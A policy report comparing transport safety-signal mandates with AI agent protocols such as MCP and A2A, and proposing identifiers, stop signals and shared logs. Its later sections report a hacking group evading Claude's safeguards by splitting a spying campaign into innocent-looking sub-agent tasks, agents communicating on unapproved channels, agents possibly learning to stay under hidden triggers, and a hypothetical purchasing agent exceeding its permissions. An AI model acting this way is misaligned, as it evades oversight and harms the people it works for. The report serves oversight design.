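A purchase also helps other owners. When 20% of cars have the device, a new buyer gains $200, and existing owners gain another $200 in total because each now meets one more equipped car. The purchase is worth $400 to society and costs $250, but the buyer counts only their own $200 gain and declines. With these numbers, nobody would buy the device voluntarily while between 12.5% and 25% of cars have it, even though each purchase would be worth more to society than it costs.

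Buyers' expectations also matter. People keep cars for many years, so a buyer might pay for a device that will become useful later, but only if they believe other people will buy it too. A mandate with a firm date is one way to convince them, and it is much more convincing than a proposal that may not become law.

Suppose instead that s is $300 and c is $250. Every buyer gains $50 even if nobody else buys, so the device can spread without a mandate, though a regulator might still want to make the message format uniform. Automatic emergency braking is closer to this case. Intermediate values of s also help. If s is $150, the share that must be equipped falls from 25% to 10%.

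The radar transponder escaped the trap because air traffic control already used the ground half of the system. The first pilot to install one got better service from controllers immediately, whatever other pilots did, so s was high. When TCAS came later, the first airline to install it could detect every aircraft that already had a transponder, so its p was high from the start. The FAA also built ground stations for ADS-B Out years before it required most aircraft to transmit.

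A regulator can also change the calculation by refusing access to owners who don't comply. If a is what an owner loses as a result, the condition becomes p × b + s + a ≥ c. An airline would lose its whole business, while a private pilot who flies only between small country airports would lose almost nothing. Since the FAA expected owners of small aircraft to get minimal benefits from ADS-B Out, the threat of losing access probably explains most of their compliance.

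A company may decline to adopt a technology even when it no longer has to wait for others. Nearly all aircraft in busy US airspace now transmit ADS-B, so an airline that buys ADS-B In can use it at once. Yet the jet in the 2025 Washington collision didn't have it. Midair collisions are so rare that the expected saving to any one airline may be less than the cost, even if the public would be willing to pay for the extra safety. This is a separate reason for a mandate.

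### Rival explanations

Several other differences between the three systems might explain the outcomes:

| Possible cause | Aircraft | Ships | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit without equipped peers | High for transponders, low for ADS-B Out on many small aircraft | Some, through coastal authorities | Almost none |
| Cost per vehicle | Often thousands of dollars | Thousands of dollars, tiny beside the ship's value | $135–$301, under 1% of a typical new car's price |
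| Owners and turnover | About 200,000 US private and business aircraft, with a deadline for existing ones | Tens of thousands of large ships, with a deadline for existing ones | 289 million US vehicles, with a rule for new ones only |
| One authority able to deny access | Yes | Largely, through ports and flag states | No |
| Contested spectrum | No | No | Yes |
| Rival technologies | Two links, with translation | No serious rival | Two radios, without translation |
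| Independent sensors | Ground radar and pilots' eyes | Ship's radar and lookouts | Radar and cameras, improving fast |
| Disaster that moved legislators | For TCAS and ADS-B In, not clearly for ADS-B Out | Accelerated an existing rule | No |

Total cost explains the different outcomes better than cost relative to the vehicle's value, because it affected what regulators could ask for. NHTSA estimated that the simplest add-on V2V device would cost about $102. Fitting one to all 289 million vehicles would cost roughly $29 billion, about nine times the FAA's lower estimate for ADS-B. NHTSA never proposed this, so V2V depended on new cars gradually replacing old ones. Relative cost would have favored V2V, which would have added less than 1% to the price of a typical new car, while an ADS-B Out installation could cost a tenth of the value of an old light aircraft.

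A disaster helps a mandate, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The FAA justified ADS-B Out mainly by savings in fuel and time, and IMO had already adopted AIS before the September 11 attacks. Even after the Washington collision, the ROTOR Act failed in the House, where the vote of 264 to 133 was one short of two-thirds, according to DLA Piper (2026). Road deaths may move legislators less because they are dispersed. About 90 people a day died on US roads in 2015, more than died in the Cerritos collision, but no single crash was enough to justify a V2V mandate.

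Competing technologies do more harm when no one can translate between them. ADS-B went ahead with two radio links because the FAA's ground stations could translate between them. Most roads have no equipment that could do this for DSRC and C-V2X, and a hard-braking warning has to arrive within a fraction of a second, which leaves little time for translation.

Independent sensors don't rule out a mandate either, since large ships already had radar when IMO required AIS. But good sensors make a cooperative device less valuable. In the example above, if automatic braking prevented half the harm that V2V could prevent, b would fall from $1,000 to $500, and the share of vehicles that must be equipped before owners start buying would rise from 25% to 50%.

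The dispute over spectrum affected only cars, and it made V2V depend on a decision that NHTSA didn't control. NHTSA estimated the value of other uses of the spectrum at $1.9 to $3.4 billion per megahertz through 2050, or $19 to $34 billion for the single 10 MHz channel that the basic safety message required. At the same rate, the full 75 MHz would be worth roughly $140 to $255 billion. These figures are probably too high, since they assume that V2V would keep everyone else out, but they show why other industries kept asking for the band. About 20 automotive organisations commented on proposals to share it, and NHTSA's withdrawal notice in the Federal Register describes a general consensus that changes to the band would require the agency to revisit the mandate.

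Four causes remain that these three cases can't separate. Aircraft and ships largely had someone other than their peers using the signal, an authority that could refuse them entry, a fleet small enough to retrofit by a deadline, and uncontested spectrum. Cars had none of these. The causes are also connected. For example, the FAA runs air traffic control and writes the rules for entering its airspace, so it can require the ADS-B signals it benefits from. Two other American mandates combine the causes differently.

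### Positive Train Control

Positive Train Control (PTC) slows or stops a train automatically if the engineer passes a red signal or drives too fast. Equipment along the track sends the train its speed limits and permission to proceed, and a computer on the locomotive applies the brakes if the engineer doesn't comply.

US accident investigators first recommended studying automatic train control in 1970, but the mandate took another 38 years. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. A bill was already before Congress, and the president signed it 34 days after the crash. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* cites estimates by the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, that installation would cost about $14 billion and maintenance $850 million a year.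 The FRA put the safety benefits at $90 million a year, less than a ninth of the maintenance cost alone. It also projected large savings from more efficient operations, but these depended on a more advanced system that US railroads weren't installing.

Unlike vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication, positive train control (PTC) benefits a railroad even if no other railroad adopts it, because a railroad that equips its own track and locomotives can stop its own trains. But that benefit was still well below the cost, and railroads had judged earlier versions uneconomic to install nationwide. Interoperability mattered because many trains run on other companies' track. The law didn't prescribe a technology, but it required each visiting locomotive to respond to the host railroad's system. Most of the largest freight railroads then chose closely related systems, which made interoperability easier.

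The original deadline was 31 December 2015. GAO's *Positive Train Control* reported that most railroads did not expect to meet it, and the chairman of a U.S. Senate hearing later recalled reports that none could. Congress extended it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed the equipment and met other conditions. GAO found that only four railroads had finished on their own track by the end of 2018.

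Connecting the systems took longer than installing them. By mid-2018, 93% of the freight locomotives that needed PTC had working equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. But GAO reported that at the end of 2019, only 17 of the 31 railroads that had to achieve interoperability had done so with at least one other railroad. Before PTC was complete, an Amtrak derailment that it would have prevented killed eight people in Philadelphia in May 2015, and two more fatal accidents happened in 2017 and 2018 on track where it was being installed.

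The Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that positive train control (PTC) was operating on all 57,536 required route miles, two days before the final deadline. Forty-one railroads had complied, with the help of about $3.4 billion in federal grants and loans.

PTC weakens the idea that a mandate succeeds only if owners benefit from the equipment. It also weakens the idea that cost is the deciding factor, since the equipment cost about $55,000 per locomotive and some small railroads run used locomotives worth $75,000. But the mandate covered few enough companies for the FRA to inspect one by one, and it came from a statute that the agency couldn't set aside. Congress could also postpone the deadline without abandoning the goal, partly because no other industry was about to take over the tracks.

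### Remote ID for drones

Remote ID is a harder test, because drones have many owners and the equipment gives those owners almost no benefit. The FAA calls it a "digital license plate". A drone broadcasts its identity, its position and the operator's location by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Owners of older drones can attach a separate module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead of the operator's location. Modules cost roughly $100 to $300 when the rule took effect, a large share of the price of a cheap drone.

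According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), the FAA published its final Remote ID rule in January 2021 and required manufacturers to comply by September 2022 and operators by September 2023. It then delayed enforcement against operators until March 2024 because many would have found the original deadline difficult or impossible to meet. Owners can fly without Remote ID in designated areas, such as some model-aircraft fields.

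At the end of 2022 there were about 727,000 commercial drones and 1.69 million recreational ones, roughly twelve times the number of private and business aircraft. The commercial fleet was expected to pass one million by the end of 2025, according to an FAA forecast that GAO cited in 2026. In the adoption condition, b is close to zero because ordinary drones don't use each other's signals, and s may be negative because the signals are mainly meant to help the police find the operator. Only the penalty gives an owner a reason to comply. But the FAA could get the equipment into new drones by regulating manufacturers, and hobbyists replace drones much sooner than drivers replace cars.

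Counting the drones that comply is difficult because the registry lists owners and doesn't record who is transmitting. A larger problem is that the state, local and tribal police forces GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID. To find out who owned a drone, they had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who typically answered within 48 hours, while a small drone's battery usually lasts well under an hour. A version of the equipage calculation applies here too. If 90% of drones transmit but only 10% of the officers who respond can read and trace the signal, the system works in 9% of cases. When GAO reported, the FAA was developing a link to its registry for police but had no completion date.

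The FAA had proposed that drones also send their data over the internet, for example through mobile networks. It dropped this requirement after finding more difficulties than it had anticipated, but said it expected the industry to develop the network version anyway. Commercial operators told GAO that they needed network data to manage drone traffic, but that companies were generally unwilling to build network systems alongside the compulsory broadcast, partly because of signal interference. NHTSA had similarly relied on carmakers to develop V2V warnings. Remote ID suggests that a mandatory minimum doesn't reliably lead companies to build the rest.

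Remote ID and V2V both involve millions of owners, offer the first buyer nothing, and work mainly through manufacturers. The FAA completed its Remote ID rule but NHTSA did not complete its V2V rule, so neither the number of owners nor the lack of benefit to the first buyer can fully explain why V2V failed. These two factors better explain why people don't buy such equipment voluntarily, which is consistent with China's experience with V2V.

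Remote ID also avoided a fight over spectrum by using Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which already had frequencies and cheap chips. That makes the spectrum dispute a more likely reason the V2V mandate failed. But the dispute overlapped with the rivalry between DSRC and C-V2X and with an incoming administration that disliked new regulations, and no case here has one of these without the others. The legal basis also differed. Congress had ordered PTC by a fixed date, whereas V2V was NHTSA's own proposal, which the agency could leave unfinished for almost seven years without missing a statutory deadline.

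## How AI agents communicate today

Companies, not regulators, wrote the main protocols that AI agents use. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to connect agents to each other. Both companies later handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects.

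### From agent to tool: MCP

Suppose a traveller asks an AI travel agent to book a trip to Lisbon that fits around her meetings. The travel agent needs her calendar, which a separate program holds. In MCP's terms, the application that runs the travel agent is the host, and the program that gives access to the calendar is a server. The server can run on the same computer as the host or elsewhere.

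1. The host connects to the server, and they exchange the protocol versions and features they support.
2. The host asks what the server offers. The answer can include tools (functions to run, such as "find free days"), resources (data to read, such as the calendar itself) and prompts (templates for common requests).
3. The AI model reads the description of each tool, written in ordinary language, and requests a call to one of them with particular dates.
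4. The host decides whether to allow the call, and may ask the traveller first.
5. The server runs the function and returns the free days, which the host passes to the model.

The model never contacts the calendar directly, so the host can block any call. A server's request for the model to write something must also go through the host. But publicly available servers vary in quality and in their permission systems, as *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* points out.

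### From agent to agent: A2A

The airline could offer a "book a seat" tool over MCP, but the travel agent would have to manage every step itself. With A2A, the travel agent hands the whole job to the airline's own agent, which can ask questions, take several hours or refuse. The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now oversees MCP, describes A2A in terms of four objects: the Agent Card, the task (a unit of work with an ID and a current state), the message, and the artifact (whatever the task produces, in this case a ticket).

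Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A exchange into six stages. The booking might go as follows:

1. **Discovery.** The travel agent fetches the airline's Agent Card from a standard location on the airline's website. As Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, explain, a card has 14 possible fields. Eight are compulsory, including the agent's name, description and skills. The travel agent's AI model reads the card and decides whether to use the airline's agent, without a person checking.
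2. **Authentication.** The card lists the login methods that the airline accepts, such as an API key (a secret code issued to each customer) or OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons. The travel agent attaches its credential to every request, and the 2025 specification from Google requires the airline's server to check it each time.
3. **Initiation.** The travel agent sends a message asking for a return ticket to Lisbon on given dates for under €300. The airline's agent could answer a simple question, such as one about baggage, immediately. For a booking, it creates a task and returns the task's ID.
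4. **Execution.** The airline's agent marks the task as "working" and searches for seats. The travel agent can ask for updates at intervals, keep a connection open to receive them, or give an address where the airline can notify it.
5. **Interruption.** The cheapest seat costs €340, so the airline's agent pauses the task and asks for instructions. The travel agent consults the traveller and replies, and the task resumes. The airline's agent might also pause to request another credential, perhaps for the traveller's loyalty account. The specification doesn't limit the number of interruptions.
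6. **Termination.** The task ends in one of four states, which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists as completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. If it is completed, the travel agent receives the ticket. These states are final, so a later change of flight needs a new task.

#### What each side can see

Each side of the exchange learns only what the other chooses to send:

| | What the travel agent can see | What the airline's agent can see |
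|---|---|---|
| The other side's identity | The website's address and the claims on the Agent Card | The credential that comes with each request |
| The other side's AI model, tools and memory | Nothing | Nothing |
| The traveller's instructions | All of them | Only what the travel agent includes in its messages |
| Progress on the booking | The task's state and any updates | Every step it takes itself |
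| The result | The ticket it receives | The ticket and how it made the booking |

This suits both companies. The airline doesn't have to reveal its software or how it sets prices, and the travel agent doesn't have to reveal that the traveller would have paid €400. But if the ticket has the wrong date, the travel agent's records show only the request it sent and the ticket it got back. They don't show whether the airline's AI model misread the request or its reservation system failed, which makes it harder to decide who should pay.

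The airline's agent may also delegate part of the job, such as booking a connecting flight, to a partner airline's agent. Authentication in A2A covers one connection at a time, so the partner checks the airline's credential and may never learn that the request began with a travel agent or a traveller.

### Discovery, identity and payment

A2A defines what an Agent Card contains but not how to search for one. The travel agent has to already know the airline's web address, or get it from a registry or from whoever configured the software. AGNTCY, a project that Cisco started in 2025, is building directories for finding agents. It is also building SLIM, a secure messaging system to run underneath protocols such as A2A.

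Identity is harder to establish, because a login works well between companies that already have an account with each other but doesn't help an airline judge an unfamiliar agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises most of the internet's basic protocols, set up a working group in 2025 on authenticating automated visitors to websites. In its approach, the visitor signs each web request so that the website can recognise a known company's agent and reject an impostor. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has published one standard for identifiers that don't depend on a central registry and another for digital credentials that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. W3C didn't design either for AI agents, but some agent projects use them.

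A2A already relies on IETF standards for its web connections, its OAuth logins, the standard location of the Agent Card, and the definitions of MUST and SHOULD in its specification. Engineers have also submitted many drafts to the IETF for naming, finding and connecting agents. These show interest but little more, because anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. W3C has community groups working on agent protocols and on WebMCP, which would let a web page offer its functions as tools to an agent in the browser. These groups can publish specifications, but not formal W3C standards.

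Payments have attracted the most competing projects. In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, in which a shopper signs a statement of what the agent may buy. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month, starting with purchases inside ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had already released x402, which lets a website charge an agent small sums in digital currency, and Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes. These projects overlap only in part, because proving that the traveller approved a purchase is separate from moving the money. But an airline that wants to sell through every major AI assistant may have to support several of them.

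### Who controls the specifications

The Linux Foundation took over A2A in June 2025. MCP followed in December, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation within the Linux Foundation. OpenAI (2025) describes the new foundation's purpose as neutral stewardship and lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare as supporters. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving agents instructions about a particular project, and Block contributed an open-source agent called goose. Willison (2025) reports that these eight companies joined as "founding platinum members" at $350,000 each. The Agentic AI Foundation lists IBM, Oracle and Ericsson among its lower-tier members.

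Since the handover, Anthropic can no longer change MCP's licence or direction alone. The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. Most of these maintainers work for companies that build or sell agents. To adopt MCP as a voluntary consensus standard, a US regulator would therefore have to consider whether customers and small developers have enough say to meet OMB's requirement for a balance of interests.

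Both specifications have changed often:

| Date | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | First version | |
| March 2025 | New login rules and a new way to connect over the web | |
| April 2025 | | First version |
| June 2025 | Removal of a feature for bundling requests, added in March | Transfer to the Linux Foundation |
| July 2025 | | Version 0.3, with a new location for the Agent Card |
| November 2025 | Support for long-running operations and server identity | |
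| 2026 | Draft of a major revision under review by mid-year | Version 1.0, with new names for the basic commands |

The A2A changes, which the Agentic AI Foundation sets out for developers, can break older software. An agent written in May 2025 would look for the Agent Card in the wrong place and send commands that version 1.0 doesn't recognise, unless the other side still supported the old version. The draft MCP revision would go further than earlier ones by making the core of the protocol stateless, so a server would no longer have to keep track of a client's earlier requests.

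Such frequent changes are normal for young software but awkward for a legal requirement. The FAA gave aircraft owners almost ten years to install ADS-B Out. MCP went through four versions in just over a year, so with a similar deadline, a rule that named one of them would probably have been out of date before anyone had to comply.

### How many agents use the protocols

By the usual measures, A2A and MCP have been widely adopted. More than 50 technology companies, including Salesforce and SAP, endorsed A2A within months of its release. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted MCP in early 2025. When Anthropic donated MCP that December, it reported more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software development kits.

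Endorsements and download counts are both imperfect measures of how widely a protocol is used. An endorsement takes almost no effort and doesn't commit a company to using the protocol. Downloads reflect activity, but much of it is automatic, because many companies' systems download a new copy of each software kit every time they test a program. One busy team can account for thousands of downloads a month.

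Guirao Aguilera and colleagues looked for working A2A agents by checking 36.1 million domains from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for Agent Cards. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

The scan misses several kinds of agent:

- Agents on a company's internal network, which outsiders can't reach.
- Agents whose cards are available only through a registry or by private arrangement, both of which A2A allows.
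- Agents that still use an older format. The researchers accepted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires, and one of these fields didn't exist in earlier versions.
- Agents on websites that Common Crawl doesn't include and, probably, many with a card on a subdomain rather than the company's main address.

The number of A2A agents could therefore be far higher than 310. If the scan found only one in a hundred, there would be about 31,000. The scan could also overstate adoption, because a valid card doesn't show that anyone uses the agent, and some of the 310 are probably demonstrations. It does show fairly clearly that very few companies publish an agent on their main website for strangers' agents to find, which is the use most like a ship's or an aircraft's broadcast.

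Agents can be widely used even if A2A isn't. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 57% of professionals said they had agents in production. The survey came from LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, so its respondents were probably keener on agents than most. The agents they reported may use only MCP or no common protocol.

The adoption condition from the previous section, p × b + s ≥ c, helps explain why MCP is ahead. A company that builds an MCP server for its own database can use it immediately with one AI application, so s, the value without other adopters, is high. An airline that publishes an Agent Card gains almost nothing until other companies' agents look for it, so s is close to zero. A2A is more useful from the start inside a large company, which can put it on both ends of the exchange, much as Volkswagen's V2V cars can at least warn one another.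 A public scan can't detect this internal use.

### Interoperable Context

A customer who switches to a new agent may have to explain everything again, even if both agents use MCP and A2A. On 7 December 2026, Nvidia, OpenAI, Microsoft and the software company Notion announced a group to address this problem. In their founding letter, Interoperable Context (2026), the four companies commit to expanding support for standards that let customers take their "context" with them. Their examples of context are shared knowledge bases, instructions, plugins, documents and skills (reusable written procedures for particular tasks). An engineering team could then try a new coding agent that already had the old one's instructions.

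The letter allows conversation histories, memories and personalisation to stay private within one company's product, and acknowledges that providers may need to protect information about their models and systems. It contains no deadline and no test of whether a company has kept its commitment.

Memories are excluded, although one of the founders seems to want them included. *英伟达、微软、OpenAI 宣布结盟以推动AI智能体数据互通* (杨, 2026), published on a Chinese technology site, reports that Notion founder Ivan Zhao told Bloomberg that skills, memories and plugins were among the things agents read and write that nobody can yet make truly interoperable. Notion started the effort and then approached Microsoft. Zhao said that in the previous month agents had produced more of Notion's data than people had, so the company has a strong interest in whether other products can use that data.

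Memories may record a user's health or finances, so there are good privacy reasons to be careful with them, but a user could consent to moving them. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop held in March, proposes a protocol for personal memory that persists and moves between services. Its backers include Amazon Web Services and the Mozilla Foundation. The four companies in Interoperable Context have started with instructions and documents, which are easier because they are mostly files that customers already have.

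Anthropic and Google weren't among the founders. Anthropic's absence seems odd because it created MCP and Agent Skills, two of the four existing standards that the letter names as foundations. The letter doesn't mention A2A, which came from Google. It's too early to read much into these absences, because the group has invited others to join and companies can make their products compatible without joining. But if both companies are still absent in a year, Interoperable Context will look more like one side of a commercial rivalry than an industry-wide standard.

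### Converging or fragmenting?

The case for convergence is strongest at the layer between agents and tools, where Anthropic's main competitors use MCP and help fund the body that governs it. Among protocols between agents, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in 2025, removing a serious rival. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* also argues that most of the remaining projects complement one another because they standardise different boundaries. On this reading, the long list of protocols is no more a sign of fragmentation than the use of different protocols for email and web pages.

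There are signs of fragmentation in payments, where several large companies are promoting their own schemes, and in identity, where no method has a comparable lead. China's seven guidance documents on agent interconnection could add a separate national system. Even two agents that comply with A2A may be unable to communicate, because version 1.0 offers three ways to encode and send the same messages and requires each agent to support only one. One of their developers would then have to add support for the option the other agent uses.

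The evidence for convergence on MCP is much stronger than the evidence for convergence on A2A. Companies have built thousands of MCP servers, whereas the evidence for A2A's lead among agent-to-agent protocols is mostly endorsements, a merger and use that outsiders can't measure. A newcomer could still displace A2A, and so could MCP, because a company can put an agent behind an MCP tool and skip A2A.

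Fragmentation would also do less damage to agent communication than it did to V2V. A DSRC car needs a new radio to receive C-V2X messages, but an airline can support a second agent protocol by installing more software, and AI models may make translation between protocols even easier. However, translation works only for information that companies are willing to share, so it can't move a traveller's preferences to a new agent if the old agent's provider keeps them private.

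## Safety benefits of a common protocol for AI agents

A common protocol makes AI agents cheaper to connect, which doesn't by itself make them safer. Justifying a mandate on safety grounds requires a further benefit, such as making agents easier to trace or stop. Aircraft and ships are the natural precedent, although they report different information about themselves than AI agents do.

### How far the transport analogy goes

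A ship reports its position, and a nearby crew can check it with radar. An AI agent reports who it works for, what it may do, what it is able to do and what it intends. No instrument can detect these from outside, so the other party needs different evidence:

| What the agent reports | Possible evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A signature that matches a registered key | Whether someone stole the key |
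| Authority | A signed permission from the owner | Whether the owner wants this particular action |
| Ability | Tests, audits and past results | Performance on a new task |
| Intention | A stated plan | Whether the agent will follow it |

Authority is in one respect easier to prove than position. An owner's signature can show that the owner authorised a purchase, because signing creates the permission, whereas a ship's signature can't show where the ship is.

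An agent's ability is harder to prove. Chan and colleagues point out that a customer can test finished software without knowing how reliable the agent that wrote it generally is. But they doubt that anyone can usefully certify whether an agent will ever break a safety rule, and a careless certificate can mislead people. They give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

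The incentives also differ, because the crews of two nearby ships both want to avoid a collision, whereas a seller's agent may profit from exaggerating what it can deliver.

Several lessons from transport still apply to AI agents. The Black Hawk that sent no ADS-B data for two years shows that a duty to transmit needs regular checks. ADS-B and AIS show how expensive it is to add proof of identity after a format has spread, and Überlingen shows that a required response must take priority over other instructions. The equipage calculation applies to any function that both sides must support. Reliance on independent sensing as a backup does not carry over to AI agents. Their backup has to come from checking results and limiting what each agent can do.

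### Six proposed functions

Chan and colleagues list many of the functions that a common protocol could support. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar but stricter set. They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from many specialised agents working together. Safety rules would then have to cover interactions between agents as well as individual agents.

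| Function | Message | Who acts on it | Harm it could limit | Layers to standardise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The agent's ID, linked to a responsible party | Other agents, investigators, courts | Fraud and damage that nobody answers for | Identity |
| Proof of authority | A signed permission with limits | The agent that receives a request | Unauthorised purchases or access | Identity, format |
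| Common logs | Records of messages, tool use and approvals | Investigators | Repeated failures | Format |
| Stop signal | A signed order to slow down, pause or stop | Every agent working on the task | Damage that spreads quickly | Identity, format, response |
| Commitment | Agreed terms, often with a deposit | An escrow service or a court | Broken agreements | Format, response |
| Shared monitoring | Activity data from several companies | A regulator or joint monitor | Collusion, or harm split into innocent-looking parts | Identity, format |

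All six also need a channel, but existing web connections can provide it.

#### Identifiers

Chan and colleagues would give an ID to each *instance* of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, memory and tools, so two customers of the same AI company would have agents with different IDs. Existing identifiers are more limited. A login token usually works with one service, so it can't link an agent's actions across several, and an internet address may not identify a single agent because many users may share it. A persistent ID could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

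Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent to their proposed market only if its ID was tied to a verified legal owner, including agents created by other agents. This would make it harder for one person to pose as thousands. Chan and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and using fake accounts to stream it. But they warn that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that leaked records of an agent's activity could help attackers choose targets.

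#### Proof of authority

A login shows who is making a request, but not necessarily what the agent's owner has permitted. A signed permission could specify the allowed actions, a spending limit, an expiry date and whether the agent may delegate. Suppose a company lets its agent spend up to €10,000 per order, and that agent lets a sub-agent spend up to €2,000. A supplier that receives both permissions can check the whole chain and reject a €3,000 order from the sub-agent.

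The details are far from settled. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action and how it might convey its intent. They also asked how to keep permissions narrow when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Their project starts with agents inside companies and leaves untrusted outside agents for later, although a common protocol would matter most in dealings between strangers. NIST later wrote that many of the problems have existed in identity systems for decades, so existing standards may solve a good part of them.

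#### Common logs

If agents from two companies mishandle a booking, investigators need to put both companies' records in chronological order. Tomašev and colleagues call for standardised logs that include prompts, tool calls and the state of the agent's environment. Each entry would also contain a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone changed an old entry, its hash would no longer match the copy in the next entry, which would reveal the tampering.

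A company could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone outside the company should hold a recent hash. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. Complete logs may contain trade secrets or personal data, so a rule would have to limit who can read them.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants AI companies to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases, ideally with outside researchers. Companies may hesitate to report embarrassing incidents. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting, as in aviation, though accountability would probably still require some government intervention.

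#### Stop signals

A stop signal has to reach every agent working on the task. Suppose one agent delegates to three others, each of those delegates to three more, and so on through four rounds, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents. If the first agent stops and each handover of the signal succeeds 95% of the time, then on average the signal reaches only 81% of the agents in the last round, and about 20 of the 121 keep working. If a directory could contact every agent directly with the same reliability, only about 6 would keep working. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems to track all delegated work.

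They also propose "circuit breakers", like the rules that pause trading on a stock exchange during a crash. A sudden rise in transactions might first make each one more expensive, then limit how many an agent can make, and finally pause everything nonessential. They would keep some of the triggers secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them.

The difficult part of a shared stop signal is agreeing on how agents should respond to it. The rules would have to specify who may send the signal and whether it overrides the owner's instructions. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer could leave a payment missing, so it also needs a safe way to pause and resume. A website that gives agents a separate entrance, as Chan and colleagues suggest, has a simpler option. It can close that entrance and leave the one for people open, which doesn't depend on agents obeying a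 signal.

#### Commitments

Agents could make a promise more credible by leaving a deposit with a third party, to be forfeited if they break it. If a seller's agent would gain €2,000 by breaking an agreement and has a 50% chance of getting caught, the deposit must exceed €4,000 to remove the incentive (€2,000 ÷ 0.5). Chan and colleagues also imagine agents agreeing to avoid a risky activity as long as others avoid it too.

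Someone has to decide whether an agent has broken its promise. Software can easily confirm a payment, but not that a builder has repaired a roof. Tomašev and colleagues suggest AI judges for complicated cases, but acknowledge that someone could manipulate the judges. An agent may also misunderstand its user and make a binding promise that the user never wanted.

#### Monitoring across companies

Investigators can see some harms only by looking at the activity of several agents together. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had got past Claude's safeguards by dividing a spying campaign into innocent-looking tasks and giving them to separate Claude sub-agents. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* uses this case to argue that a group of agents can be dangerous even if each member seems safe. The hackers used one company's model, but an attacker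 who used several companies' models would leave each company with even less evidence.

A common task ID could help investigators connect the parts of a task, but a competent attacker would remove it. Monitoring approved messages also misses activity on channels that nobody approved. Agents may use such channels, as Greenblatt (2026) reports from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Shared monitoring would probably work better against careless companies and malfunctioning agents than against determined criminals. It would also create a powerful central institution, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that private interests, or the agents themselves, could capture it.

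### What current protocols leave out

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* compares five protocols against six functions that a self-governing group of agents would need: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, escalation to a human and an audit trail. None of the protocols fully supports any of these functions. MCP and A2A each partially support one. IBM's former protocol, ACP, and ERC-8004, a proposed set of blockchain registries for agents, each partially support two. The Agent Network Protocol supports none, even partially.

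The low scores matter less for ordinary transactions, because two agents don't need to vote to make a purchase. The more serious gaps are in escalation and audit. A2A can pause a task for more input, and an MCP server can request information from the user, but neither protocol specifies when a decision must go to a person. A2A's official Traceability extension labels related messages so that investigators can connect them, but it doesn't protect the records from tampering. MCP gets partial credit for audit because its tool calls produce structured records, but it doesn't protect them from tampering either.

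A2A's developers could fill these gaps without replacing the protocol, since it allows extensions with new data, commands and task states. When the study appeared, none of A2A's four official extensions dealt with governance. MCP would be harder to adapt because it connects an application to a tool, so each deliberating agent would have to act as both.

### A purchasing agent goes wrong

*An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that puts an AI agent in charge of purchasing. To save time, staff let the agent use an existing software account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has bought items outside company policy, awarded contracts without competition, renewed others at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. No named person is responsible for the agent, and the evidence is scattered across chats,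 prompts and tool logs.

In a similar example, Forkast's *What Is Agent Identity* gives the purchasing agent its own cryptographic identity, a defined set of permitted actions and a human owner, the procurement director. Suppose Bradshaw's company had done this, and that it and its suppliers also used a common protocol with the functions above:

1. The agent orders laptops, although its permission covers only office supplies. The supplier's agent reads the permission and rejects the order.
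2. The supplier's agent reports the rejection to the procurement director, using the contact linked to the agent's ID.
3. The director sends a stop signal. The purchasing agent stops, and other suppliers' agents put its unfilled orders on hold.
4. Auditors use the order IDs to match the company's logs with the suppliers' and find any other improper orders.

The company could have prevented much of the damage by itself:

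| Error | What the company could do alone | What a common protocol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Items outside policy | Block them in its purchasing system | Suppliers can reject them too |
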